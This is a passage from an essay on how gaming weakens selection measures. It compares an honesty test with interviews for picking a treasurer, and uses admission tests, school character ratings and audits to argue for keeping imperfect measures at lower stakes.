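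In some interviews, the interviewee secretly answered questions at random. None of the interviewers reported noticing, and they felt they had got to know these people about as well as the others. When the researchers asked students to choose between methods, the students even tended to prefer a random interview to none. People can evidently form a coherent impression of someone from meaningless answers.

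An employer could reply that these interviewers were students, that grades are unusually easy to predict from past grades, and that honesty might show in a conversation even if academic ability doesn't. Interviews can also be *structured*, meaning that every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers against a guide. Sackett and colleagues, whose review lowered many earlier figures for hiring methods, estimated a validity of 0.42 for structured interviews in predicting job performance and 0.19 for unstructured ones. But structure improves an interview by making it more like a test, so this evidence doesn't favour unaided judgement.

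### How bad must the test get?

We can use the figure for unstructured interviews to work out when the association should prefer an interview to the test. Suppose an interview has a validity of 0.2 for honesty. This is an assumption, because honesty may be harder or easier to predict than job performance.

In the earlier example, where less honest applicants tend to be better at gaming (a correlation of −0.5), the test's validity was (1 − s/2) / √(2 − s + s²), where s rises with the amount of gaming. The test's validity falls to 0.2, the same as the interview's, at s ≈ 1.37, so the interview is better only when s is higher than that. The table gives the break-even points for other alternatives and for the case where gaming skill is unrelated to honesty.

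| Alternative to the test | Its validity | Break-even s if the less honest game better | Break-even s if gaming skill is unrelated to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | 0 | 2 | None |
| Unstructured interview | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| A much better interview | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Gaming can therefore cut the test's validity from 0.71 to almost 0.2 before a typical interview becomes the better choice. At s = 1, the top tenth of a large pool by test score would be 0.62 standard deviations more honest than the average applicant, compared with 0.35 for the top tenth by interview. But the margin is much smaller if the association can conduct a good interview.

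Nobody on the committee can observe s directly, so the committee would need some evidence of how scores relate to conduct, such as the audits suggested earlier. It should also compare the interview and the test under the same conditions, because the validity of either one among relaxed volunteers is little evidence of its validity among anxious applicants.

The break-even point matters less if the committee can use both the test and the interview. Suppose s is 1.37, so that each has a validity of 0.2, and the two are related only because both partly reflect honesty. Their average has a validity of 0.28. If some applicants are good at fooling both, raising the correlation between the results to 0.5, the average still has a validity of 0.23. Dropping either would lose information, provided the committee can combine them sensibly, which the students in the interview experiment could not do.

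### Universities that dropped admission tests

American universities recently carried out something like this comparison. In 2020, many selective universities stopped requiring the SAT or ACT, the standard admission tests, because the pandemic made them hard to take. Critics had long wanted this change because wealthier students score higher on average and can pay for coaching.

Some universities restored their test requirements after reviewing the effects of suspending them. MIT did so in 2022, saying that scores, especially in mathematics, helped it predict who would cope with its courses. Dartmouth and several others followed in 2024.

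*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and Tine, 2024) examined first-year grades at a group of the most selective colleges. Students with the top SAT score of 1600 earned grades averaging 0.43 points higher, on a 4-point scale, than students who scored 1200. Students with a high school average of 4.0 earned grades less than 0.1 points higher than those with 3.2. Richer and poorer students with the same test score earned similar grades.

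A test that people had been coaching for decades still predicted university grades better than school grades did. School grades are also open to pressure from parents and from teachers who want to help their pupils, and they bunch together near the top. Dartmouth's researchers also found that when scores were optional, some applicants from poorer backgrounds withheld scores that would have helped them, because they compared themselves with the university's average and didn't realise that admissions staff took their circumstances into account.

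These figures don't settle the argument about admission tests, because they come from a few very selective colleges and concern first-year grades, which are only part of what a university wants. The University of California's governing board decided in 2020 to phase out the tests even though a faculty task force had found that scores predicted students' results better than school grades did. A university may accept worse predictions in order to widen access, but it should say so rather than claim that the tests predict nothing.

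### Grading schools on character

Another American case shows a good reason to reject a measure for one purpose while keeping it for another. In 2016 a group of California school districts with about a million pupils planned to include character in their school ratings. Pupils would describe their own self-management, awareness of other people and similar traits in a survey, and their answers would count for 8 per cent of their school's rating.

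Angela Duckworth, whose research on perseverance helped make such traits popular, opposed the plan in a newspaper essay called *Don't Grade Schools on Grit*. She had developed surveys of this kind and still defended their use in research, but she thought nobody should use them to reward or punish schools. Teachers might coach pupils to give better answers, and reference bias could make demanding schools look worse, because their pupils may judge themselves more harshly.

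*Promise and Paradox* (West et al., 2016) reported a pattern of this kind in Boston. Within each school, pupils who rated themselves as more conscientious tended to have better attendance and make more progress. But pupils at certain sought-after charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, rated themselves lower on average than pupils elsewhere, even though their test results were improving faster. A researcher would therefore have learned something from the survey by comparing pupils within each school, but an official who used it to compare schools might have penalised some of the better ones.

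Early findings from the California districts were more encouraging, since schools whose pupils rated themselves highly tended to have better academic results. But those pupils answered in a trial, before anything depended on their answers, so the findings can't show what would have happened under the new ratings.

The 8 per cent weight would have limited the damage from gaming, but it wouldn't have corrected the reference bias. If a survey ranks schools in the wrong order, giving it a small weight reduces the error in the overall rating but doesn't remove it. Anyone who wants to keep such a measure needs to know which of the two problems it has.

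### Keeping the measure and lowering the stakes

Muller, Davies and Duckworth reach similar conclusions by different arguments. They would keep imperfect measures but let less depend on them. Muller does not object to police using crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars. An officer gains nothing by leaving a burglary out of those reports, and may even want more patrols. But if the same reports decide who gets promoted, officers have a reason to hide crimes.

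In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies recommends using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and treating a bad figure as a reason to investigate instead of acting on it directly. The last recommendation also answers his third question, since an investigation can show that nothing is wrong.

Suppose 10 of 100 treasurers are stealing, and their associations can afford 20 thorough audits. If they audit at random, they will catch 2 thieves on average. If they audit the 20 treasurers with the most unexplained gaps in their books, they might catch 6. Most of the people they audit are honest, but an audit takes only an afternoon of their time. If the associations instead dismissed everyone with gaps, these honest treasurers would lose their posts. If half of those 6 thieves learn to hide the gaps, the audits still catch 3, one more than the average for random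 audits.

Lowering the stakes can also make a measure useful again after gaming has spoiled it. In the example where the less honest are better at gaming, the test has a validity of 0 at s = 2. If the association relied on the test less, halving the advantage that a high score brings, and applicants halved their gaming in response, s would fall to 1 and the test's validity would rise to 0.35.

The association can lower the stakes of the test but not of the post of treasurer, and applicants will put their effort into whatever decides who gets it. If the committee moves weight from the test to the interview, some applicants will stop buying coaching books and start rehearsing answers. This is still an improvement if interviews are harder to fake or if applicants have to divide their effort, but it doesn't remove the incentive to game the selection.

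Davies sees the need for indirect measures as a sign that managers don't trust the people they manage, and thinks they should try to build enough trust to do without such measures. One of his readers replied that a high-trust organisation can suffer worse fraud than a low-trust one. An association about to hand its bank account to someone new therefore seems to have good reason to keep at least some checks while trust develops.

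Value capture is harder to prevent in this way, because it can happen even when nothing official depends on a measure. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life in its Human Development Index. The committee that produced the index warned in a long accompanying report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Nguyen, drawing on the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, recounts that most people ignored the report and that governments became very eager to move up the ranking, although a higher place brought no money or other concrete reward.

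If the association published its applicants' test scores, members might start to think of the treasurer as "the one who got 92", whatever weight the rules gave the test. The committee could keep the scores to itself and tell members what it found in the accounts. When it reviews the appointment a year later, it could start with the bank statements and look at the old score only to check whether the test had been useful.
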